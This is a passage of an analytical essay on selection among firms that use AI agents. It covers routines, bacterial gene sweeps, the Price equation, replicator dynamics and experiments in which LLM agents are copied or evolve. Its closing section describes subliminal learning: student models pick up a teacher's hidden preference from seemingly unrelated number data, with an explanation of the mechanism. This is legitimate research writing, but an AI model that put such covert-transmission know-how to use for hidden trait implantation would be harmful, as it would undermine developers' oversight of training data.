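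Not everyone agrees that selection requires reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* presents a computer model in which evolution continues without offspring because the competitors change their surroundings. A firm changes its surroundings in a comparable way when it leases every warehouse near the farms. It seems reasonable to count a lasting firm's growth as selection if the firm grows because of how it differs from its rivals and keeps those differences.

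### Routines and the firms that carry them

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter thought that firms mostly follow routines, or regular ways of ordering stock, hiring people or deciding how much to invest, rather than working out the most profitable action each time. Routines play the role of genes in their theory. They persist, so a firm tends to behave next year much as it did this year. Firms with profitable routines expand while others contract, and a firm that is doing badly may look for a better routine or copy a rival's.

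Nelson and Winter's theory allowed from the start for both owners growing and owners copying one another. They called it "unabashedly Lamarckian", after the French naturalist who believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. In their theory, a firm can similarly learn a new routine and keep it.

Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen later put this into Hull's terms, most fully in *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010). They treat routines as replicators and firms as the interactors that carry them. They also insist that a routine is a disposition, meaning an organisation's tendency to do something when certain things happen, which exists even while nobody is acting on it.

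This helps with the easiest kind of copying, in which Tansley's owner watches Harrow's vans and copies their delivery date but not the forecast rule behind it. Tansley then shares some of Harrow's behaviour but not the disposition that produced it, and in an ordinary year nobody could tell the difference from the deliveries. Anyone who measures a strategy's share should therefore count only firms whose agents would also act alike when conditions change.

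Nelson and Winter expected routines to be hard to imitate, because much of a routine consists of skills that employees can't fully put into words. In an AI agent, the prompts and much of the workflow exist as text and code. For those parts at least, the comparison of routines with genes fits AI agents better than it fitted the firms of 1982.

### How a useful gene spreads among bacteria

When a bacterium divides, each daughter cell inherits the whole genome. Suppose one cell acquires a gene for digesting a new food. Its descendants multiply faster than the other cells and eventually crowd them out. Every surviving cell now carries the useful gene, along with all the other genes the first cell had, including the useless ones. The population has lost nearly all its genetic variety because every cell has the same recent ancestor. Biologists call this a genome-wide sweep.

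Bacteria can also take up DNA from cells that are not their parents. If this happens often enough, the useful gene spreads to many lineages before any one lineage can crowd out the rest. In this gene-specific sweep, the gene still ends up everywhere, but the rest of the genome remains as varied as before and the lineages keep roughly their old shares of the population. The outcome depends on how fast the gene moves between lineages compared with how fast the lineage that had it first grows.

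Biologists can work out afterwards which kind of sweep took place. In *Population Genomics of Early Events in the Ecological Differentiation of Bacteria* (2012), Jesse Shapiro and colleagues compared the genomes of twenty *Vibrio cyclitrophicus* ocean bacteria from two groups that had recently begun to specialise in different habitats. Genome-wide sweeps would have left differences between the groups all along the genome, but the researchers found consistent differences in only a few regions. They concluded that those regions had swept through each group without the rest of the genome.

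The other kind occurs in nature too. Bendall and colleagues (2016) followed bacteria in a freshwater lake for nine years. One population of green sulphur bacteria gradually lost almost all its genetic variety, as it would in a genome-wide sweep. Other populations in the same lake had stretches of DNA that seemed to have spread independently.

In the parts trade, a firm corresponds to a lineage, its strategy to the useful gene, and everything else about the firm to the rest of the genome. This gives a test with two measurements. The first is how much of the strategy's gain came from firms that already used it growing, and how much from other firms switching to it. The second is what happened to the differences between firms in traits unrelated to the strategy.

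Suppose that after three harvests Harrow has grown from 10% of the trade to 25%. Five rivals have copied its strategy and still hold 10% each, while the four that refused have shrunk to 25% between them. The strategy's share has risen from 10% to 75%, a gain of 65 percentage points. Harrow's growth accounts for 15 of those points and copying for 50, so about 77% of the spread was lateral. (If the copiers also grew after switching, the sum would be harder, and the Price equation, a formula from population biology, is one way to do it.)

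For the other measurement, suppose that Harrow closes on Saturdays and lobbies against fuel taxes, neither of which helps it sell belts. If Harrow takes over the trade by growing, every parts dealer will close on Saturdays and lobby against fuel taxes. If its rivals copy only its stocking strategy, they will keep their own opening hours and politics.

### A franchise, a free tool and a secret

The two measurements can disagree. Suppose that Harrow sells franchises. A local operator funds and owns the shop and keeps the profit after paying a fee, but he has to adopt the whole package, including the agent, the prices and the Saturday closing. The operators hold the new resources, so by that measure the strategy has spread by copying. But Harrow's irrelevant habits have spread with it, as irrelevant genes do in a genome-wide sweep. A contract can transfer an entire way of doing business between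 strangers, although bacteria rarely transfer an entire genome to one another.

It also matters who can change the agents. If each operator can rewrite his agent's instructions, he is a separate owner who has bought a copy. If only Harrow can, and it can alter every shop's agent overnight, the agents follow Harrow's instructions. Harrow's control has then grown, even though other people own the shops.

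An open-source tool is an easier case. Suppose a retired programmer publishes a free program that predicts the harvest and orders stock, and all ten dealers install it within a week. None of them grows at the others' expense, and each keeps its own hours, customers and politics. This is an almost pure gene-specific sweep. The programmer had no share of the trade before or after, so which owner won can't explain why the trade changed. It must have changed because this tool was better than the ones the dealers had before.

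At the other extreme is a hedge fund with a secret trading system whose agent has found a pattern in wheat prices. The fund reinvests the profits. The system can gain share only if the fund does, and the fund's other habits gain influence along with it. Both measurements show that the owner grew, but they can't show whether the fund or the system caused the growth, because neither ever appears without the other.

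As long as the fund and its system stay together, selection on the owner and selection on the strategy are two descriptions of the same growth. An observer would learn more if they were separated. If the fund switched to a mediocre system and still beat its rivals because it could borrow more cheaply, the owner's advantages would be the better explanation. If an employee took the system to a struggling competitor and that competitor began to grow quickly, the system would be the better explanation.

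The fund can still copy its secret system internally, perhaps to trade barley and maize as well, but if it collapses before anyone else learns the secret, every copy is lost. Dawkins called DNA in this position a dead-end replicator. An example is the DNA in a chicken's wing, which can't pass to the next generation as the DNA in its egg can.

### Copying on purpose

Tansley's owner studies Harrow and decides what to copy, whereas bacteria don't choose which genes to take from one another. It might therefore be misleading to speak of selection at all. Perhaps the trade changed simply because ten managers made sensible decisions, in which case their reasons, and not the strategies, explain the whole change.

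Lewontin's principles don't exclude deliberate choice. Boudry and Friederich agree that the principles can still be met when intelligent breeders supply both the variation and the standard of success. But they think the replicator's point of view adds little in such cases. For example, it is simpler to say that people breed cocker spaniels because they like floppy ears than to say that the spaniels' genes manipulate people into breeding more of them by giving the dogs floppy ears.

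In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of success and control which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without such control. They objected that Boudry and Friederich largely assumed central control. Where anyone can copy and modify an agent cheaply, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread, they thought the process was closer to an ecosystem than to breeding.

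In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replied that selection by many separate breeders still counts as breeding. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without a central programme, making their own choices and often not thinking much about the breed. He added that a variety of breeders makes it less likely that one type of AI will take over, since breeders with different tastes have produced very different dogs.

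Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry conceded that this is probably true and carries some risk, but pointed out that breeders judged dogs by outward traits for thousands of years while knowing nothing about genetics.

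Both sides accept that breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, so they disagree mostly about what selection will produce. Boudry seems right that rival owners are breeders, since each decides which agent to run. But his argument from variety is much weaker for these owners than for dog breeders. A shepherd and a duchess can each keep the dog they like, because neither loses her dog if the other's is faster. Ten parts dealers all need sales, and one who prefers an agent that waits for a manager's signature will lose customers to the other nine. Competition pushes the dealers towards a single standard, which dog breeders never had.

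Boudry and Friederich also accept that competition between companies can lead to results that none of them intended. They note that Darwin placed "unconscious selection" between deliberate breeding and blind nature. A farmer who keeps his best animals may change the breed over time without meaning to. Similarly, Tansley's owner means to sell more belts next summer but has no plan for how the whole trade should work. His reasons explain why he copied Harrow, but explaining why every dealer ended up with the same strategy also requires knowing which strategies brought in more money.

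Müller and colleagues' point about outward behaviour also applies to the owner who copies Harrow's agent. His foresight covers only the parts of the agent that he understands, and he may copy the rest by accident.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model foresight and selection operating together. In their basic model, individuals keep the behaviour they inherit. The population can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the best behaviour starts out rare, because the few who have it must first multiply. Learning removes that delay, and agents that generate several variants of themselves and keep the best can adapt faster still. But if the agents judge the variants by the wrong standard, generating more of them only leads to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection on real results can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly.

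Lo and Zhao's agents learn from experience and experimentation rather than by copying competitors, so their model fits Tansley only loosely. But it shows that deliberate choice and selection can work at the same time, even in opposite directions. If all ten dealers choose their agents by harvest-week sales, they may soon all choose the same one, which neglects year-round customers. Any dealer who refuses to copy it will then seem to be making a mistake until the others begin to lose those customers.

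## Owner growth and copying compared in a numerical model

Harrow's success will change who owns the parts trade only if the other nine dealers take long enough to copy it. Simple arithmetic gives the minimum delay.

Call Harrow's strategy A. To keep the sums short, suppose the nine rivals all use one older strategy, B. Each firm starts with 10 units of resources, so each holds 10% of the trade. A firm that uses A grows by 20% a period, and a firm that uses B grows by 5%. A period could be one harvest year. Every owner reinvests his profits, nobody pays for a copy, and A earns as much when all ten firms use it as when only Harrow does. (The last assumption flatters A, since a good strategy is often worth less once everybody has it.)

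If nobody copies A, Harrow has about 62 units after ten periods and each rival has about 16, so Harrow has 30% of the trade. Its share rises to 62% after twenty periods.

Now suppose all nine rivals switch to A after two periods. By then Harrow has 14.4 units and each rival has just over 11, so Harrow holds 12.7%. From then on A runs the entire trade, but Harrow's share stays at 12.7% because all ten firms grow by 20% a period.

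### How the copying lag sets the originator's share

The same sum works for any copying lag. Let *p* be the originator's starting share and *L* the number of periods before the rivals copy. Harrow's resources grow by a factor of 1.2ᴸ in that time and everybody else's by 1.05ᴸ. Only the ratio between the two growth factors affects the shares, so let *R* = 1.2 / 1.05, or about 1.143. The originator's share when the rivals copy is then

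share = *pR*ᴸ / (*pR*ᴸ + 1 − *p*).

Harrow starts with one unit for every nine its rivals have, and each period of exclusive use multiplies that ratio by 1.143.

| Copying lag, in periods | *R*ᴸ | Harrow's final share | Each rival's final share | Part of A's spread that came from Harrow's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 12.7% | 9.7% | 3% |
| 5 | 1.95 | 17.8% | 9.1% | 9% |
| 10 | 3.80 | 29.7% | 7.8% | 22% |
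| 20 | 14.45 | 61.6% | 4.3% | 57% |

A ends up with the whole trade in every row, but Harrow's irrelevant habits, such as closing on Saturdays, are found only in Harrow's own share of the trade.

Harrow owns more than half the trade only once *R*ᴸ exceeds 9, which requires a lag of 17 periods. This lag depends heavily on how good the strategy is. If A grew by 6% a period and B by 5%, it would be more than 230 periods. If A doubled a firm's resources every period, it would be only four, and a lag of two periods would already give Harrow 29%. A seven-month lag can therefore be harmless in a slow trade but decisive in one where the best agent lets its owner double in size every quarter.

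### Separating growth from copying with the Price equation

All nine rivals copied at once in these examples, which made it easy to tell how much of A's spread came from Harrow's growth. Usually some firms will be copying while others are still growing. The Price equation, which George Price devised around 1970, can separate the effects of copying and growth.

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Let *q*ᵢ be firm *i*'s share of the trade at the start of a period and *q*ᵢ′ its share at the end. Let *z*ᵢ be 1 if the firm uses A at the start and 0 if it uses B, and let *z*ᵢ′ be the same thing at the end. A's strategy share, written *z̄*, is the sum of *q*ᵢ*z*ᵢ over all ten firms, so its change is Σ*q*ᵢ′*z*ᵢ′ − Σ*q*ᵢ*z*ᵢ. Adding and subtracting Σ*q*ᵢ′*z*ᵢ gives

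Δ*z̄* = Σ(Δ*q*ᵢ)*z*ᵢ + Σ*q*ᵢ′(Δ*z*ᵢ).

The sum Σ(Δ*q*ᵢ)*z*ᵢ measures owner growth. Δ*q*ᵢ is the change in a firm's share of the trade, and *z*ᵢ is 0 for every firm that began with B, so the sum is the share gained by firms that already used A. The sum Σ*q*ᵢ′(Δ*z*ᵢ) measures the contribution of copying. Δ*z*ᵢ is 1 for a firm that switched from B to A and 0 for a firm that kept its strategy, so the sum adds up the new shares of the firms that switched.

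Suppose all ten firms grow for one period and then three rivals copy A. After growth, Harrow has 12 units and each rival has 10.5, for a total of 106.5. Harrow's share rises from 10% to 11.27%, so owner growth contributes 1.27 percentage points. Each rival holds 9.86%, so the three that copy A contribute 29.58 points. A's share rises from 10% to about 40.8%, with owner growth explaining about 4% of the increase and copying the other 96%.

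Biologists usually write the equation in statistical form:

*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

Here *w* is a firm's growth factor and *w̄* is the average growth factor, 1.065. Cov(*w*, *z*), the covariance of growth and strategy, is 0.0135. It is positive when the firms that use A grow faster than the rest. E(*w*Δ*z*), the average change of strategy weighted by growth factor, is 0.315. Dividing both by 1.065 gives the same 1.27 and 29.58 points.

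The split between copying and growth depends somewhat on timing. If the three rivals copy A before the period's growth, they also grow by 20% and A ends at 43.2%. Applying the equation to the whole period attributes about 98% of the rise to copying, because the copyists' extra growth counts as part of their switch. If copying and growth are treated as two separate steps, growth accounts for about 10%. Both calculations are correct, so a figure like "96% copying" means little without the dates on which firms switched.

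The choice of which descendants to assign to which ancestors matters more. Frank points out that the equation allows any assignment. The calculation above treats Tansley after the switch as the descendant of Tansley before it. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, instead measures a person's cultural fitness by how many learners that person influences. By that standard, the three new copies of A descend from Harrow's agent, and the 10 units that A ran at the start have become 43.5. Because no descendant differs from its ancestor, selection accounts for the entire rise.

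The same event is therefore 4% selection if owners are the units and 100% selection if strategies are. This quantifies the claim that copying moves selection from owners to strategies. But the equation doesn't determine which units to use. That depends on facts about the trade, such as whether A would do equally well with a different owner.

Some biologists think the equation is useless because it is true by definition. Frank reports that Matthijs van Veelen and his colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to always score one more goal than the other side. Frank agrees that it is a tautology but says that rewriting a quantity can reveal relations that were hard to see. That seems to describe its use here fairly. The equation splits last year's change into parts but can't predict next year's, because it includes nothing about who will copy whom.

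*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends the Price equation to firms that employ AI agents. It separates competition between firms from selection among the people and AI agents inside each firm. This could help someone study a single large company, but the equation has no separate term for strategies that one firm copies from another, and this copying accounts for nearly all of the change in the example.

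### Why growth and imitation produce the same curve

Suppose a trade magazine publishes A's share of the market every year but not who owns what. In general, its readers can't tell from those figures whether a few firms grew or many firms copied.

Take growth first. Let *x* be A's share, and let *g*_A and *g*_B be the growth rates of resources under A and B. If resources grow continuously, then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*g*_A − *g*_B).

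This is the replicator equation for two strategies, a standard equation in evolutionary theory. Strategy A spreads slowly while it is rare, fastest when it has half the market, and slowly again when little of B remains. If the growth rates are constant, the solution is the formula for Harrow's share, with time replacing the copying lag.

Now imagine a trade with thousands of equally large dealers who spend all their profits, so that no firm ever grows. Every so often each owner looks at another dealer chosen at random. If the other dealer earned more, he copies that dealer's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings. A fraction 1 − *x* of the owners use B, and each has a chance *x* of looking at a dealer who uses A. If A earns *π*_A and B earns *π*_B, then A's share changes at the rate

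d*x*/d*t* = *k* *x*(1 − *x*)(*π*_A − *π*_B),

where *k* measures how readily owners switch. This is the replicator equation again, since *k* affects only the speed. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives an elementary proof for very large populations. It holds even if owners compare only their latest results rather than their averages.

Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, a discussion paper that became a 1998 journal article, argues that a sensible owner with little memory would make the chance of copying proportional to the difference in earnings, because this guards against mistaking luck for skill. Suppose a safe way of stocking parts always earns 3, while a risky way earns 10 with a probability of 40% and otherwise nothing, for an average of 4. When a safe dealer and a risky dealer compare results, the safe one is ahead 60% of the time.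 If owners copy anyone who did better, the trade will drift towards the safe strategy, although it earns less on average. Under Schlag's rule, a lead of 7 is more likely to be copied than a lead of 3, so the pull towards the risky strategy is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 and the pull towards the safe one is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The difference of 1 equals the risky strategy's advantage in average earnings.

Real owners may not copy so carefully. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) applies the replicator equation to politics and acknowledges that proportional imitation is still an untested assumption there. Fontanari also mentions problem-solving experiments in which a rule with some random error best described how people copied.

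The curve doesn't depend on this one rule. *Riemannian game dynamics* (2016) lists three kinds of imitation that lead to the replicator equation. In one, an owner ignores the other dealer's profits and becomes more willing to copy as his own fall. Fontanari shows that a rule that isn't proportional to the difference in earnings generally leads to a different equation. But when only two payoffs are possible, as with A and B, *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) proves that even a rule that doesn't depend on the size of the difference gives the replicator equation, though at a different speed.

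Growth and imitation also give similar results when calculated period by period. Suppose a tenth of the dealers in the large trade start with A. If A spreads by growth, at the rates in the ten-firm example, it has 29.7% of the trade after ten periods and 61.6% after twenty. If it spreads by imitation, with *k* set to match that speed, it has 28.6% and 60.0%. Nobody could tell these curves apart in real sales figures. But after twenty periods, the dealers who started with A own 62% of the trade under growth and still own 10% under imitation.

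Nettle's simulations of singers show that a trait can spread along almost the same curve whether selection favours it, opposes it or has no effect. In each of three simulations, 1,000 singers learned from the previous generation for twenty generations, and songs became steadily more predictable, along almost identical curves. In the first, singers with predictable songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot the surprising parts. In the third, singers with complicated songs attracted more learners, but the learners forgot so much that songs became more predictable anyway.

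A very detailed record might still contain clues about whether owners grew or copied each other. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) compares three models, including one of competition and one of imitation, that share the replicator equation in continuous time but behave very differently when everyone updates in steps. In *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?*, Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2014) study how likely a single newcomer is to take over a small population. They find that growth and imitation generally give different probabilities if a strategy's earnings depend on how many others use it, unless selection is weak. The difference largely disappears when earnings are constant, as they are among the ten dealers. An observer would need to know how owners decide whom to copy in order to use such clues, and it would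 be easier to ask who owns the firms.

Archaeologists have faced a similar question about farming, which spread across Europe at about one kilometre a year. Farmers may have moved in and multiplied faster than the hunter-gatherers, or the hunter-gatherers may have learned to farm. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated mixtures of the two and found that realistic amounts of learning hardly changed the speed. Ancient DNA was far more informative than the speed. Early farmers contributed most of the ancestry of Neolithic Europeans, and the simulations matched this only if fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a hunter-gatherer to farming each year.

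In the simplest model of LaPolice and colleagues, a learning rate of only 0.1 per generation was enough to bring the early farmers' contribution to ancestry below half. In the parts trade, ownership records could serve as the evidence in place of ancient DNA. A small amount of copying could likewise change who ends up with the trade without noticeably changing how fast A spreads.

### When the originator keeps inventing

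So far, Harrow has found only one good strategy. Suppose it finds another each time its rivals catch up, and each new strategy beats the previous one by the same margin as A beat B. The rivals still need only two periods to copy each strategy.

Each two-period lead multiplies the ratio of Harrow's resources to its rivals' by *R*², or about 1.31. Ten such leads multiply it by *R*²⁰, the same as one twenty-period lead, so Harrow again ends up with 62% of the trade. Gaps between the leads don't change this. If Harrow takes three years to think of something new, all ten firms grow equally in the meantime and Harrow keeps its share.

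Fast copying therefore doesn't protect the rivals if the same firm is always first. Copying explains 97% of the first invention's spread, yet the inventor, Harrow, eventually takes over most of the trade. In this version, each strategy spreads to all ten firms and is then replaced by the next, while Harrow keeps growing. Someone who studied a single invention would see selection among strategies and could easily miss the slower selection among owners.

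Someone has to invent new strategies, because owners can't copy a strategy that nobody uses. *Evolutionary games on graphs* calls imitation "non-innovative" for this reason. If all ten dealers only copied, they would all end up using A and never switch.

The result is different if each invention goes to one of the ten dealers at random. After twenty inventions, dealers will have averaged two each, but it would be quite ordinary for one to have had four and another none. The first would then be 2.9 times as large as the second. After a hundred inventions, in roughly 30% of pairs of dealers, one would be at least 3.8 times as large as the other.

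Biologists call this kind of change drift. Ownership becomes unequal through luck rather than selection among owners, because the lucky dealer is no more likely than the others to have the next idea. But if his growth lets him pay for more research, his luck could lead to a lasting difference between owners, which selection could act on.

### Which owners still gain when everyone copies

A firm's relative size at any time is its starting share multiplied by *R* for every period in which it used the better strategy while others did not. An owner can gain more of those periods by inventing more often or by copying sooner. If Tansley copies Harrow after one period and the other eight dealers take five, Harrow ends with 16.7% of the trade, Tansley with 14.6% and each slow copyist with 8.6%. Tansley does nearly as well as Harrow without inventing anything. If Tansley always copies this quickly,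 its lead over the slow dealers will grow with every new invention.

Selection also continues to act on any difference between owners that rivals can't copy. If everybody uses A but one dealer borrows more cheaply and grows by 21% a period instead of 20%, his share rises from 10% to 11.6% in twenty periods. An owner who reinvests his profits will also outgrow one who spends them, even if their agents are identical.

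Inventing usually uses up resources, so an inventor can end up worse off than its rivals if they copy quickly. With a copying lag of two periods, Harrow's lead makes it 1.31 times as large relative to its rivals as it would otherwise be. If the research used more than about 23% of Harrow's resources, Harrow would end up smaller than the dealers who waited and copied. With a lag of five periods, Harrow could use up to 49% and still end up larger. As copying gets faster, selection among owners increasingly favours good copyists over good inventors, until nobody has much reason to fund the next idea.

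## Experiments in which successful AI agents are copied

A good strategy often earns less when every firm uses it, because some strategies work by taking advantage of people who behave better. The ten-firm model left out this effect. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when the users of AI agents copy each other in such situations in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They published a first version in February and later repeated the work with newer models.

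### Copying a model and an attitude

The simulation has 512 users, each with a language model and an attitude, either collective or selfish. The model designs a strategy to suit the attitude, and a short program carries it out. The revised version offers three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini), so there are six combinations of model and attitude.

The programs meet in groups to play one of three games. In the public goods game, a player either keeps a point or puts it into a pot. The pot doubles and everyone gets an equal share. In the collective risk game, everyone gets two points if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps an extra point either way. In the common pool game, the players harvest a shared stock, such as fish. If they all hold back, they take half the stock and it grows back completely, but if they all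 take as much as they can, nothing is left after one round. In all three games, the group does well if enough players cooperate, but a player can score more by leaving that to the others.

Users may then copy the model and attitude of someone else, with a probability that rises with the difference in payoffs. The usual formula for such a rule is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp[−*β*(*π*_other − *π*_own)]),

where *π*_other and *π*_own are the two users' payoffs and *β* measures how strongly users respond to the difference. When *β* is 1, as in the main simulations, a user copies somebody who earned one point more with a probability of 73%, and somebody who earned one point less with a probability of 27%.

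In the February version, users who copied got a new strategy that the same model had written for the same attitude, rather than the successful program itself. One copy in ten changed at random. It is as if Tansley rented Harrow's model and gave it the same one-word instruction without seeing Harrow's prompts.

Willis and colleagues measured welfare efficiency, which is 0% if the users' combined welfare is as low as possible and 100% if it is as high as possible. The table gives the revised results for three values of *β*.

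| Game | Groups of 4: *β* = 0.25 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 4 | Groups of 64: *β* = 0.25 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 71% | 65% | 49% | 19% | 4% | 1% |
| Collective risk | 67% | 57% | 56% | 26% | 23% | 24% |
| Common pool | 83% | 91% | 94% | 24% | 15% | 8% |

In groups of 64, selfish settings dominated all three games. Welfare efficiency in the public goods game is the fraction of moves in which a player contributed to the pot, so 4% means players almost never contributed.

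Part of the reason is that a player who contributes a point to the pot gets back half a point in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss is nearly twice as large. Retaliation also works less well in a large group. If one of a program's three partners stops contributing, the program will detect it and may stop too, which gives the partner a reason to keep contributing. One defector among 63 partners hardly changes the number of contributors.

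The February version offers another explanation, group selection. Some small groups will by chance contain only collective users, who do very well together and attract imitators. If half the users are collective, this happens in one in sixteen groups of four, but almost never in groups of 64. This kind of luck can't be the main cause, though, because the results barely changed when the researchers had each agent play sixteen games between rounds of copying instead of four, which makes meeting only cooperative partners less likely.

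A selfish instruction didn't always lead to bad behaviour. In the common pool game with groups of four and the highest *β*, 87% of users ended up with selfish Gemini, and welfare efficiency was 94%. Gemini's selfish strategies were more likely than the others to start by cooperating, which matters a great deal when one greedy round can empty the stock.

The winning model also changed between versions. In the February version, an exploitative Claude Haiku 4.5 won every public goods simulation. In the revised version, selfish GPT-5.4 Mini was the most common choice in large groups. The gap between small and large groups appeared in both versions, so it is the safer finding to rely on.

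Willis and colleagues warn that the users in their model can see each other's payoffs and have no brand loyalty or switching costs. They present the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast. Lowering *β* doesn't reproduce loyalty, because users with a *β* close to zero copy about half the time whatever the payoffs are. A loyal user would switch only if the difference in payoffs was large.

The simulation also doesn't let any user's share grow, an omission that matters more for rival owners. Each user always counts as one of 512, so someone who earns twice as much as everyone else still can't run two agents the next time. The simulation therefore shows which strategies spread under this limit, but not whether the most successful owner would have bought out the rest first.

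### Habits that pay off too soon

People who copy others can also go wrong by comparing results too early. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula as above to model people who copy each other's ways of using AI. A person can work without AI, ask it for suggestions or let it do most of the work. Zhong and colleagues assume that asking for suggestions cuts errors in learning a skill by 20% and the variation between people's results by 5%, and that letting the AI do most of the work cuts both by half.

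When anyone can copy anyone, people who let AI do the work win because their results are immediately better. But a population that only asks AI for suggestions overtakes them after 18 generations. Its results vary more, so occasionally someone does exceptionally well and everyone else can learn from that person. Asking for suggestions can win if people mostly copy within their own group and the boundaries between groups are strong. These findings depend on assumed effects of AI, which the researchers did not measure themselves.

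The parts dealers would run the same risk if they judged agents only by harvest-week sales.

### When bankruptcy does the selecting

In the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, reworded copies of profitable agents replace bankrupt ones, but no agent decides to copy another. The twenty agents differ only in their prompts. They all use Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in each round they all get the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

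An agent starts with 1,000 units of money and earns 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it is also fined 500 for each wrong answer, so it needs to be right 80% of the time to break even. At first the agents were right 37% of the time, and the average agent lost about 215 units a round. After 25 rounds of bankruptcies and replacements, accuracy had reached 94%.

The other market has no fines but charges one unit for each token of output. The average answer in this market shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The surviving prompts instructed agents to answer at once and show no working. At the end, the average agent was still losing about 60 units a round, so selection for shorter answers was probably still under way.

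Nobody told the agents how the market paid or how they were doing, so they couldn't have planned any of this.

Repeatedly rewording a prompt might change it in some direction even without a market. To check, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral version in which two random agents left each round and random survivors supplied the prompts for their replacements. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. This rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it is large enough to suggest that rewording by itself tends to produce more careful instructions. Some of the improvement in the first market may therefore not be due to selection. The fall to 10% is better evidence of selection, because accuracy rose in the neutral version.

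After 25 rounds, an average of 6.7 of the twenty original agents still had descendants in the neutral version, compared with 5.1 in the market that punished mistakes and 1.3 in the market that charged for length. In the market that charged for length, the largest family made up 93% of the population on average. Faster turnover can't explain the difference between that market and the neutral version, because both replaced about two agents a round.

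A family's share of the population is close to a strategy share, but nothing in the experiment resembles an owner share. An agent that had saved 3,000 units still answered one question a round, like a newcomer, so its wealth protected it from bankruptcy but didn't let it do more business. The agents also had no owners to check their answers. A dealer whose agent got nine sums out of ten wrong would surely intervene, however cheap the agent was. But some mistakes are harder to spot than a wrong sum, and checking costs money.

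### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for length, even though that market had no rule about accuracy. Accuracy and output length are what biologists call correlated traits, which change together because they share a cause. A model does long multiplication better when it writes out the steps, which uses tokens. Across the 1,751 agents that Pilgrim and colleagues tested, the correlation between accuracy and output length was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was nearly as high in the neutral version, so it came from the model, not the market.

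Suppose all ten parts dealers pay for their agents by the token. Tansley's bill is the lowest, so the other nine copy its prompts. If Tansley's agent saves tokens by not double-checking part numbers, the other nine dealers will also send out more wrong belts. They didn't want these errors and won't see them in the bills they compared.

A dealer who copies Harrow can leave out the Saturday closing if he suspects it is useless. He can't do this with correlated traits, because the trait he wants and the one he doesn't want have the same cause. He could look for another way to save money or start counting the cost of returned belts, which would put a price on accuracy too. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market that charges for both mistakes and length, but haven't done so yet.

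### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A rival who copies an agent by distillation may also acquire traits he did not intend to copy. In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model can pick up its teacher's preferences from data that seem unrelated to them.

In the experiment that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. Then they train a student model on the rest, without telling it about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before training. In one of the paper's own tests, which used wolves, the share of answers that mentioned the animal rose from 9% to 50%.

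The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model, and a little mathematics shows why. Suppose they begin with identical weights, and a small change *d* in the teacher's weights gave it its love of cats. Let *J* be a table of how much each output on the number task changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step changes the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*, where *η* sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and *d* is

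*d* · (*ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*) = *η*|*Jd*|²,

which is never negative. When the student learns to produce the teacher's numbers, its weights therefore also move in the direction that made the teacher love cats. If the two models started from different weights, they have different tables and this argument no longer works. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the original theory covers only a single training step, whereas real training takes many.

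In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared starting point isn't essential, though for a while it had looked as though it might be. They trained students on number lists from teachers that had learned to prefer an animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference. The table shows how often a student of a small model called Pythia liked the animal more than every control did, and how much its preference typically rose when that happened. The last row also includes OLMo, a model with a different design.

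| What teacher and student had in common | Share of runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither starting weights nor order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the design of the model | 14% | 2.5 points |

All these shares are higher than chance would explain, but most of the effect disappears when the models differ. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often needed such long training that the student became worse at ordinary language.

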